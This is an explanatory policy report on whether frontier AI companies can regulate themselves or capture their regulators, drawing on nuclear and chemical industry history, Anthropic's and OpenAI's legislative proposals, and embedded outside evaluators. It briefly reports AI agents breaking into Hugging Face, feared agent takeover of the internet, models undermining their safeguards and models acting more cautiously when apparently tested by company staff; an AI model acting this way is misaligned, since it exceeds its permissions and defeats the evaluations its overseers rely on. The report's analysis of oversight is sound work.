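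The companies also had a government regulator to fear, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a member. The commission then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. And as the title of Rees's book suggests, each company knew that an accident at another company's plant could ruin its own business.

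INPO's success is harder to prove than Responsible Care's failure. Every American nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so reactors might have become much safer even without INPO. INPO also missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the commission had noticed for years.

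### Does frontier AI meet the same conditions?

King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes have an outside threat to discipline members and an impartial way to judge compliance, often by a third party. The history of these industries suggests that it also helps if outsiders can measure what companies promise, and if companies fear that one company's accident will hurt them all.

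| Condition | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care before 2005 | Do Not Track | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable promises | Yes | Few | No agreed meaning | Some dates, few safety targets |
| Outside inspection | Yes | Not required | No | Beginning |
| Sanctions | Yes | Expulsion, never used | None | None in the White House accord; fines under some laws |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Yes | Not directly | Weak | Strongest in the EU |
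| Shared fate after an accident | Strong | Strong for accidents, weak for pollution | Weak | Partial |

Frontier AI doesn't fully meet any of these conditions. The September accord now has deadlines, but meeting a deadline to hire an auditor doesn't make a model safer. Chemical companies had to report their emissions in pounds, so researchers could discover that Responsible Care wasn't reducing them. AI has no agreed unit of risk, and developers' incident reports to California aren't public. An AI version of Responsible Care could therefore fail for years before researchers could show it.

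Outside inspection is only beginning, and sanctions are weak. California can fine a developer for violating its own safety framework, which makes the framework more than a voluntary promise, but the fines are capped at $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, cheating saved the company $59 million, so a single $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision.

The European Union comes closest to the nuclear arrangement, because the regulator behind its voluntary code of practice can impose large fines. Nobody knows yet how willing the Commission is to impose them. The US government can also badly hurt a developer, as its export controls on Anthropic showed. But that power encourages companies to keep their safety promises only if officials use it against companies that break them.

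One AI company's failure can affect the others to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, legislators proposed rules for all the leading developers. Only six companies signed the accord, so each can easily watch the others. But unlike the power companies of the 1980s, they compete fiercely for customers. A developer that delays a model to make it safer may lose business to one that doesn't, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have cited competitors when loosening their safety policies.

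## What should we make of AI companies that propose their own regulation?

Critics make two opposite accusations against AI companies that propose rules for their own industry, and call both regulatory capture. One is that the companies want weak rules, and the other is that large companies want strict rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them. Anthropic faced both accusations within seven weeks in the autumn of 2026.

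So far there is more evidence of companies weakening rules than using them to shut out rivals. It is harder to judge whether a company means what it says, but one useful sign is whether it supports rules that would cost it a lot, especially rules with a real chance of becoming law.

### How a company can profit from strict rules

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described an alliance that he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Many places in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited because the bans closed their legal competitors. The two groups didn't need to cooperate. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the bans, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping them.

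In the AI version of the story, safety advocates are the Baptists and the biggest developers are the bootleggers. Anthropic could fit both roles because it makes the moral argument for regulation and might also benefit from the rules.

The same year, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure also raises its rivals' costs enough. Suppose a rule costs every developer $30 million a year in audits and paperwork. A small developer that makes a profit of $20 million a year would have to close. If all its customers moved to a large developer and brought in $50 million a year in profit, the large developer would be $20 million a year better off after paying its own compliance costs.

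A large company that lobbies for a rule to hurt its rivals loses money unless the rule covers those rivals and the company wins enough of their business to pay for its own compliance.

### What Anthropic has asked for

Until 2026 Anthropic mostly asked for transparency laws. That June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks were now clear enough to justify binding rules. He compared frontier models to airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they fail its tests. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

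A company framework published with the essay, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, added fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. It also proposed that Congress preempt state laws only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and even then leave states free to regulate matters such as child safety.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called on the industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the internet. He argued that slowing down for a year or two would let researchers learn from current models before much more dangerous ones arrived. He proposed first placing outside evaluators in every frontier developer, then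 setting common limits among companies in democracies, and finally trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments.

On November 30 he turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, named five principles, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would have to assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents, and give sensitive details to evaluators or regulators.
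2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company, following a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Developers would have to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.
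5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The speed limit is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors, and those build theirs, without human involvement or understanding. Companies already use AI for much of the routine work of AI research, so a law has to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. A waiting period is one way to do this without listing every permitted use.

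Amodei also took a position on the two questions that have divided Congress most. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further "in most areas". He also wrote that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. This is close to the duty of care in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

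He still opposes a pause, arguing that it is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

### What OpenAI has asked for

OpenAI has been less specific. In September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told legislators that the company supported parts of Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, including independent audits of the largest developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had backed state AI laws before, but never a federal audit requirement.

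That support is hard to interpret, because the FRONTIER Act would also override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company might want the audits for safety, or it might accept them to escape the cost of the state laws. Illinois already requires audits, so the federal requirement would add less than it seems to.

On the day that Amodei published his five principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman released a memo on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the two argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding.

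If Congress enacted such limits, they could be stricter than anything in Amodei's outline, because they might stop a company from building a more capable model at all. But how strict they were in practice would depend heavily on who sets the thresholds and what counts as proof.

### Would the rules shut out smaller companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". VandeHei and Allen report that he objected to risk assessments and audits as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". A lab with one family of models can spread these costs over billions of dollars in sales, unlike a business that builds many small, specialised models.

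Fixed costs do have this effect, as Salop and Scheffman described, but it matters only if the rules apply to small businesses. In June, Anthropic proposed that the rules cover only models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, and only when the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The small developer in the earlier example would be exempt, so it would stay open and keep its customers, and the large developer would gain no competitive advantage from the $30 million it spent.

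The threshold only partly answers the objection. A developer with $600 million in revenue would spend 5 percent of it on the same $30 million of compliance, while one with $60 billion would spend 0.05 percent. The spending test could also cover a well-funded start-up with no revenue yet, the kind of newcomer a leading developer has most reason to fear. Legislators can also lower a threshold later, as California's AB 1 would, though its new computing threshold would only match the one Anthropic proposed.

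Exempting small developers spares them paperwork, but broader exemptions also leave more of the smaller models outside the law. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about these models, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

Some of Amodei's other proposals would hurt the leading companies most. The waiting period applies to a model significantly more capable than existing ones, so a company that is behind could keep working while the leader waits. Preserving liability also matters more to companies with more customers and more money to lose.

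Proposals to slow the whole industry are more complicated. Two companies racing each other may each spend billions without gaining a lasting lead, and both would save money if they could agree to go slower. Such agreements can raise problems under competition law because customers may lose better products. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. A slower pace could make the incumbents more profitable, but it could also give newcomers time to catch up.

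The proposals most likely to raise rivals' costs concern China. Amodei wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. He argues that these measures would let democracies slow down without losing their lead. They would also hold back competitors that sell cheaper models, so here Anthropic could be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Many people with no financial interest in Anthropic support the same export controls.

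The lobbying record does not fit well with the claim that the largest AI companies want strict rules in order to keep out competitors. Most of them fought SB 1047, which applied only to very expensive models, though companies with that aim should have welcomed it.

### Can safety work itself become a way of lobbying?

Metcalf argued in a 2025 article that rules meant to make AI safe are at high risk of regulatory capture. The small number of developers and their information advantage over officials support that worry and are good reasons to check safety bills carefully. But they don't show which bills companies have captured, and they would also help a company that wanted no safety rules at all.

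In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that companies' technical safety work can also influence the law. When a company develops tests for its own models, for example, legislators may start to treat those tests as the natural basis for regulation and leave the company in charge of them. This can happen even if everyone is sincere. An engineer might build the best test available, and a legislator might adopt it because nothing else exists.

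California's SB 53 looks like an example, since it makes developers publish and follow safety frameworks they write themselves, as several had already promised to do. Amodei openly hopes for this kind of influence. He founded Anthropic partly to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

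Yew and Judge's argument explains how safety work could lead to weak rules, but not how that work could exclude rivals. The argument also applies less to Amodei's November outline than to SB 53, because under the outline government agencies or licensed organisations would do the testing. Stanton quotes Amodei as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

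### The leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a weaker federal AI bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had been circulating on Capitol Hill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

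In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in several ways. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would hold them to standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The draft would also require a court to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

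Both bills would override the main state laws on frontier AI. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. The Commerce Department could not update the standards, so only Congress could strengthen them. But Hashim found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and automated AI research.

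The draft was also weaker than Anthropic's own public proposals:

| | June essay and framework | Leaked draft, October | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | Government can block or deter its use, with safeguards against abuse | Commerce Department must convince a federal court | Government can block release, training and internal use |
| Outside evaluators | A government agency, or private bodies that the government authorises and inspects | Register with the Commerce Department but certify themselves | Government agencies, or organisations they license |
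| State AI laws | Override only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework | Override on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | States free to go further in most areas |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that policymakers had wanted to see the June framework as a bill, that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He thought courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model could be abused, but not a standard so high that officials could never use that power.

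Cimino also promised to revise the section on preemption to make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. But he noted that some members of Congress are very reluctant to pass an AI law that doesn't limit state regulation.

Mowshowitz was unpersuaded, arguing that if a model might cause irreversible harm, the government should be able to stop it first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He also objected that the draft fell far short of the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic says it requires in return for preemption.

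Amodei responded on December 7, acknowledging mistakes and saying that some congressional offices had asked for the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He said that the text fell short of a formal bill, that his team had gone beyond the intended scope, and that he hadn't read it.

If so, the draft is poor evidence of what Amodei personally wants. But members of Congress were reading it and could have enacted it whatever he thought. A chief executive's essays are therefore an unreliable guide to what the company is asking for in private.

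Hashim and Mowshowitz think the draft shows a company protecting itself from the government. Anthropic had a recent reason to fear arbitrary power, since the Commerce Department's export controls had taken its models offline in June. That fear could explain the court procedure without any wish to avoid safety rules, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

### A test of sincerity

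Suppose there are two kinds of company. A sincere company supports a safety rule because it thinks the rule would reduce the risk, even if it also lowers profits. A strategic company supports whatever is best for its profits. Before hearing from a company, a legislator thinks it is equally likely to be either kind.

If a share S of sincere companies would do something, and a share T of strategic ones would do the same, the chance that a company that does it is sincere is:

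S ÷ (S + T)

Nearly every company says it supports sensible regulation, because saying so is popular and commits it to little. If 90 percent of sincere companies would say it and 80 percent of strategic ones would too, hearing it raises the legislator's belief in the company's sincerity only from 50 to 53 percent. A clause that would cost the company a lot tells the legislator more, because few strategic companies would support it:

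| What the company does | Sincere companies that would do it | Strategic companies that would do it | Chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it supports regulation | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Supports a costly clause | 70% | 10% | 88% |
| Declines to support a costly clause | 30% | 90% | 25% |

These percentages are illustrative. A more suspicious legislator, who starts by thinking that 20 percent of companies are sincere, would raise that to 64 percent for a company that supports the costly clause.

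Supporting a clause also costs a company little if the clause is unlikely to become law. If a company's endorsement raises the chance of a rule that would cost it $5 billion from 2 to 2.1 percent, the expected cost is $5 million, and the good publicity may be worth more. If the endorsement raises the chance from 40 to 45 percent, the expected cost is $250 million. Altman's 2023 request for a licensing agency was therefore weak evidence of sincerity, because Congress was unlikely to create one.

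Amodei's November proposals fall somewhere in between. Democrats take over Congress in January, which makes an AI law more likely. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

### What the companies' actions suggest

A draft bill that a company circulates in private is better evidence than an essay, because it shows what the company asks for when it doesn't expect the public to find out. Anthropic's draft counts against the company. A sincere company might still have written something similar if it believed that a Republican Congress would pass only a weak bill. That excuse is less convincing because the FRONTIER Act, which had a Republican sponsor and stronger terms, had already been before Congress for three months.

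Anthropic's record on state laws is more favourable. Amodei writes that the company helped to pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and trade groups fought at least SB 315. But the laws mostly require things Anthropic was already doing, so it gave up little by supporting them. They may even have helped it by making competitors do the same. The company was much less enthusiastic about SB 1047, which would have restricted what it could release.

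AB 1 should be a better test for every developer that has called for regulation. Its main provisions resemble what Amodei has asked Congress for, and he says states should be free to go further than federal law. A company that agrees with him should find it easy to support most of the bill, and any company that opposes it ought to explain which details it objects to.

Political spending can also be evidence of what companies and their leaders want, because it costs them money, although the sums are small for companies of this size. Amodei and Anthropic have given to groups that favour tighter rules. Brockman, who signed OpenAI's memo on limits, helped to fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that campaigned against the politician who wrote the RAISE Act. His two positions are compatible if he wants international or federal limits but dislikes state laws. However, a donor who supported limits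 only for strategic reasons would also praise limits that don't yet exist while funding opposition to the people who write actual ones.

Anthropic's unilateral delays are the hardest to interpret. In November it said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future models. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much difference such measures would make, using a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

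| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait, as proposed for the law | Delays full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company keeps it up | Delays them by about 2 and 4 weeks |
| Six-week postponement of training | Delays dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days |

The estimates are medians with a lot of uncertainty. Those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The six-week postponement matters so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

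Investors didn't seem to find the measures expensive either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced them. One day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else or thought caution would prevent a disaster.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the technology industry critic David Karpf doubts that Amodei can put his moral concerns ahead of Anthropic's interests. He points out that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown in September but did not delay the company's stock market listing. Karpf also rejects the comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks face serious government penalties if they ignore their supervisors.

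Karpf is right that a company's own monitoring arrangements are no substitute for penalties. The listing is weaker evidence, because a company that sincerely believes it must stay at the frontier to influence its competitors would want the money as much as a purely commercial one. A sincere company might also wait only 14 days by itself while asking the law to require 60, because waiting alone gives competitors a lead and a law would make them wait too. But a strategic company can offer the same excuse, so a company's refusal to act alone is little evidence of whether it is sincere.

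Anthropic's actions suggest that it is willing to give up something for safety, but they don't show that it would accept rules that seriously threatened its business. OpenAI is harder to judge because its most demanding proposal has no legislative text yet. Within each company, the people who write essays, build safeguards and meet congressional staff may want different things.

### Does sincerity matter?

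A proposal can be self-interested and still be good policy. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of the CFCs that were damaging the ozone layer, endorsed international limits on them. It was well placed to sell the substitutes. Governments agreed on limits the following year and later tightened them, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

Sincere proposals can also be bad or inadequate. Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If he is right, Congress could enact everything Amodei asked for in November, with Anthropic's sincere support, and still leave people in serious danger.

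Legislators can assess most of these clauses without knowing why a company proposed them. They can ask what a waiting period would delay, whom a threshold would exempt, or whether an evaluator that certifies itself would find problems. Motives matter more when legislators have to rely on the company's word, for example about what an unreleased model can do, how long a test takes or how much compliance would cost. They also matter once a bill starts moving through the legislature, because a company that publicly asked for a strong law may then lobby privately for exceptions.

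## Which safeguards make AI rules harder to capture?

Stopping companies from choosing and paying their own auditors is the safeguard with the best evidence. AI developers still mostly choose theirs. Evidence from banking, medicine and workplace safety gives some support to other proposals, but companies can find ways around all of them.

### Standards set by the government

On September 16, 2026, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, which was then negotiating an AI safety bill. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, several AI safety groups and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act. Above all, they wanted the government to set binding safety standards for advanced AI, because they didn't trust companies to write their own. They also asked for mandatory independent audits and minimum federal rules that states could exceed.

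California's SB 53 was arguably modeled on a company's own safety policy. Government standards would block this kind of agenda-setting.

A government that sets the standards may still let companies judge whether they meet them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which Amodei cites as a model, sets safety standards for aircraft but delegates much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. Boeing's 737 MAX passed this process before two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A House committee later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the plane's flight-control software from the agency, and Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. AI regulators would also be tempted to delegate, since developers know their models best.

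### A federal floor

A company only has to win in Congress if federal law overrides state law, but it has to keep winning in the states too if federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed. If it has an 80 percent chance of blocking a strong bill in each of ten states, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one state passes a strong law is about 89 percent. The outcomes aren't actually independent, because states copy one another, as New York did with California's frontier AI law.

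Car pollution rules show both the strength and the weakness of this safeguard. The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter limits than the federal ones if it gets a federal waiver. Other states can then adopt California's limits, and more than a dozen did. But in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked three of the waivers. A federal minimum standard for AI would have the same weakness if states needed federal permission to pass stricter laws. Companies could also seek a vague preemption clause and then ask courts to read it broadly.

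### Regulators with their own experts and money

A regulator with its own experts depends less on companies for facts. In 1983 the federal agency that supervised savings and loan associations moved a regional office from Arkansas to Texas, and most of its staff quit. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in a 2021 study that associations in the region then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere and failed more often. The associations' behavior didn't prompt the move, so the loss of examiners probably caused the difference.

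Companies can also lobby to cut a regulator's budget. In 2006 the regulator of Fannie Mae, a huge mortgage company, reported that Fannie's lobbyists had tried to get Congress to cut the regulator's funding until it had a new director. Two years later, Congress created a replacement regulator that charges fees to the companies it supervises and doesn't need a yearly vote on its budget.

Fees create a different problem if companies can choose their regulator. When the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to another federal regulator in 2007, the old regulator lost the fees Countrywide had been paying. An AI regulator could avoid this if developers had to pay its fees and could not switch to another regulator. It would still need protection from political pressure like that reported at the Commerce Department's testing centre.

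### A seat for public interest groups

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in a 1991 article that the law give public interest groups a formal role in regulation, an idea they called tripartism. A group would have the right to see all the regulator's information, take part in its negotiations with companies, and sue or prosecute a company under the same law as the regulator. If a captured official quietly let a company off, the group would know and could bring the case itself. In AI, such a group could read the incident reports that California now keeps confidential.

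American workplace safety law has a weaker version, which lets a workers' representative accompany the government's inspector. The economist David Weil found in 1991 that unionised factories got more inspections, closer scrutiny and higher fines than comparable factories without unions. This suggests that an organised group can make enforcement stricter, though unions may also be more common where the work is dangerous.

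Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that companies could capture the group too. They proposed letting rival groups compete for the seat, so that a group that became too lenient could lose it. But an official who favours the industry could still choose a friendly group, and many AI policy groups take money from developers or their executives. An overzealous group could also block a compromise that would benefit the public. Finally, each additional person given access to a developer's secrets could leak them.

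### Revolving-door limits and disclosure

Limits on the revolving door are meant to stop officials from doing favours for future employers. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers who left the securities regulator for firms that defend companies had, on average, been tougher enforcers, perhaps because they wanted to show off their skills. A waiting period before officials can join a company they regulated would therefore do some good, but a long ban on working anywhere in the industry might also remove a reason to enforce the law well.

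Companies can get around narrow limits. Federal law bars former senior officials from contacting their old agency on a client's behalf for a year after they leave, but during that year they can usually tell colleagues whom to contact and what to write.

Disclosing who drafted a bill would expose a different kind of influence. The public knows about Amazon's role in Virginia's privacy act only because the sponsor was frank, and about Anthropic's draft federal bill only because someone leaked it. The European Parliament requires the members who lead its work on a law to list the organisations that gave them input. The list doesn't show who supplied which sentence, and a company can send its wording through a trade association. Legislators could partly fix this by publishing any text that outsiders give them.

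### Liability

Liability lets courts hold companies accountable even when a regulator won't. Lobbyists can't meet a judge privately to discuss a case, and a plaintiff can force a company to hand over internal documents. State lawsuits against tobacco companies in the 1990s uncovered millions of pages of these documents, many about what the companies knew but had publicly denied.

The current test for AI is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by building AI without safeguards and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result. If the case proceeds, a court may have to decide what precautions a careful developer would have taken. SB 1047's duty of care would have raised much the same question.

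Companies can escape liability by lobbying for immunity. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. A company can also settle on terms that keep its documents secret. The attorneys general who sue companies usually have to raise money for elections.

Liability also works badly for the largest risks. A developer worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster on that scale.

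### What happened when Gujarat's factories stopped choosing their auditors

Independent evaluators could tell legislators and the public things that only the company would otherwise know. But they may be lenient with a company that can replace them. The best test of this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions. The factories chose and paid the auditors.

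In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly put about half of 473 factories under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- The auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

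Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when 59 percent actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories responded by polluting less.

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at once and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement came mainly from the rules, not from finding more honest people. But the researchers changed several things together, so they couldn't separate the effect of taking away the factories' choice of auditor from that of the repeat measurements.

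### Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders used to test AI models mostly shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Amodei and Altman promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

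Anthropic began with METR, a non-profit evaluator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and have access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task. Apollo is studying whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire is studying the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares Goodfire's arrangement to contract work.

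| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Similar access to Anthropic's own risk teams | One subject each; six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Right to publish | Anthropic has no veto | They can publish, but Transluce can't report results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within agreed categories | OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information |
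| Who can end it | Anthropic, since no law requires the arrangement | OpenAI, by not renewing the short pilots |

OpenAI's terms are weaker than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards for embedded evaluations yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships.

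The OpenAI pilots have some useful protections. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and give its unredacted findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions limited its conclusions.

#### What the public gets to see

METR's work at Anthropic shows why redaction matters even when a company can't change the conclusions. In November, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. The company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. That may be a good reason, possibly even a safety reason, but readers have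 to trust METR's judgment. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

A company that has the right to block or edit a review may not use it. Anthropic could have vetoed a lighter review published in October or removed any passage from it, but it redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The November assessment drew on much more of the company's confidential data, so Anthropic had more to keep confidential. Giving reviewers more access can therefore make their verdict better informed, but the public may see less of the evidence for it.

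METR has contradicted Anthropic at least twice, which is evidence that it doesn't just approve whatever the company writes. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

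#### Who chooses, and who pays?

METR and Transluce avoid one of the problems in Gujarat. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although it accepts free access to models. Transluce isn't charging OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic does pay another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

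The companies still choose who evaluates them. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). An evaluator that depends on a company for access may also fear losing it, as a Gujarat auditor might have feared losing a client.

Friendship could bias evaluators too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question in the title with a flat no. Gyges points to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that it would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. The law professor Lilian Edwards called embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", as quoted by Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

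Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise, but that comparison is only partly reassuring. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked the finance professor David Beim to review its supervision. Staff told him that examiners deferred too much to banks, and one recalled seeing capture set in within three weeks. Those examiners also had the backing of government penalties, which, as Karpf noted, AI evaluators lack.

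Under the Gujarat approach, someone other than the companies would assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. California's AB 1 would take the first of these steps by having the state assign them. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with money. Officials could also rotate evaluators between companies before they become too close to the staff.

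Repeating the measurements would be harder. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Two honest evaluators could also get different results because a model can react to the person testing it. Transluce found in August that frontier models tended to answer more cautiously when they seemed to be talking to an AI company's employee, though the effects were small on average.

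### Could safeguards make the rules worse?

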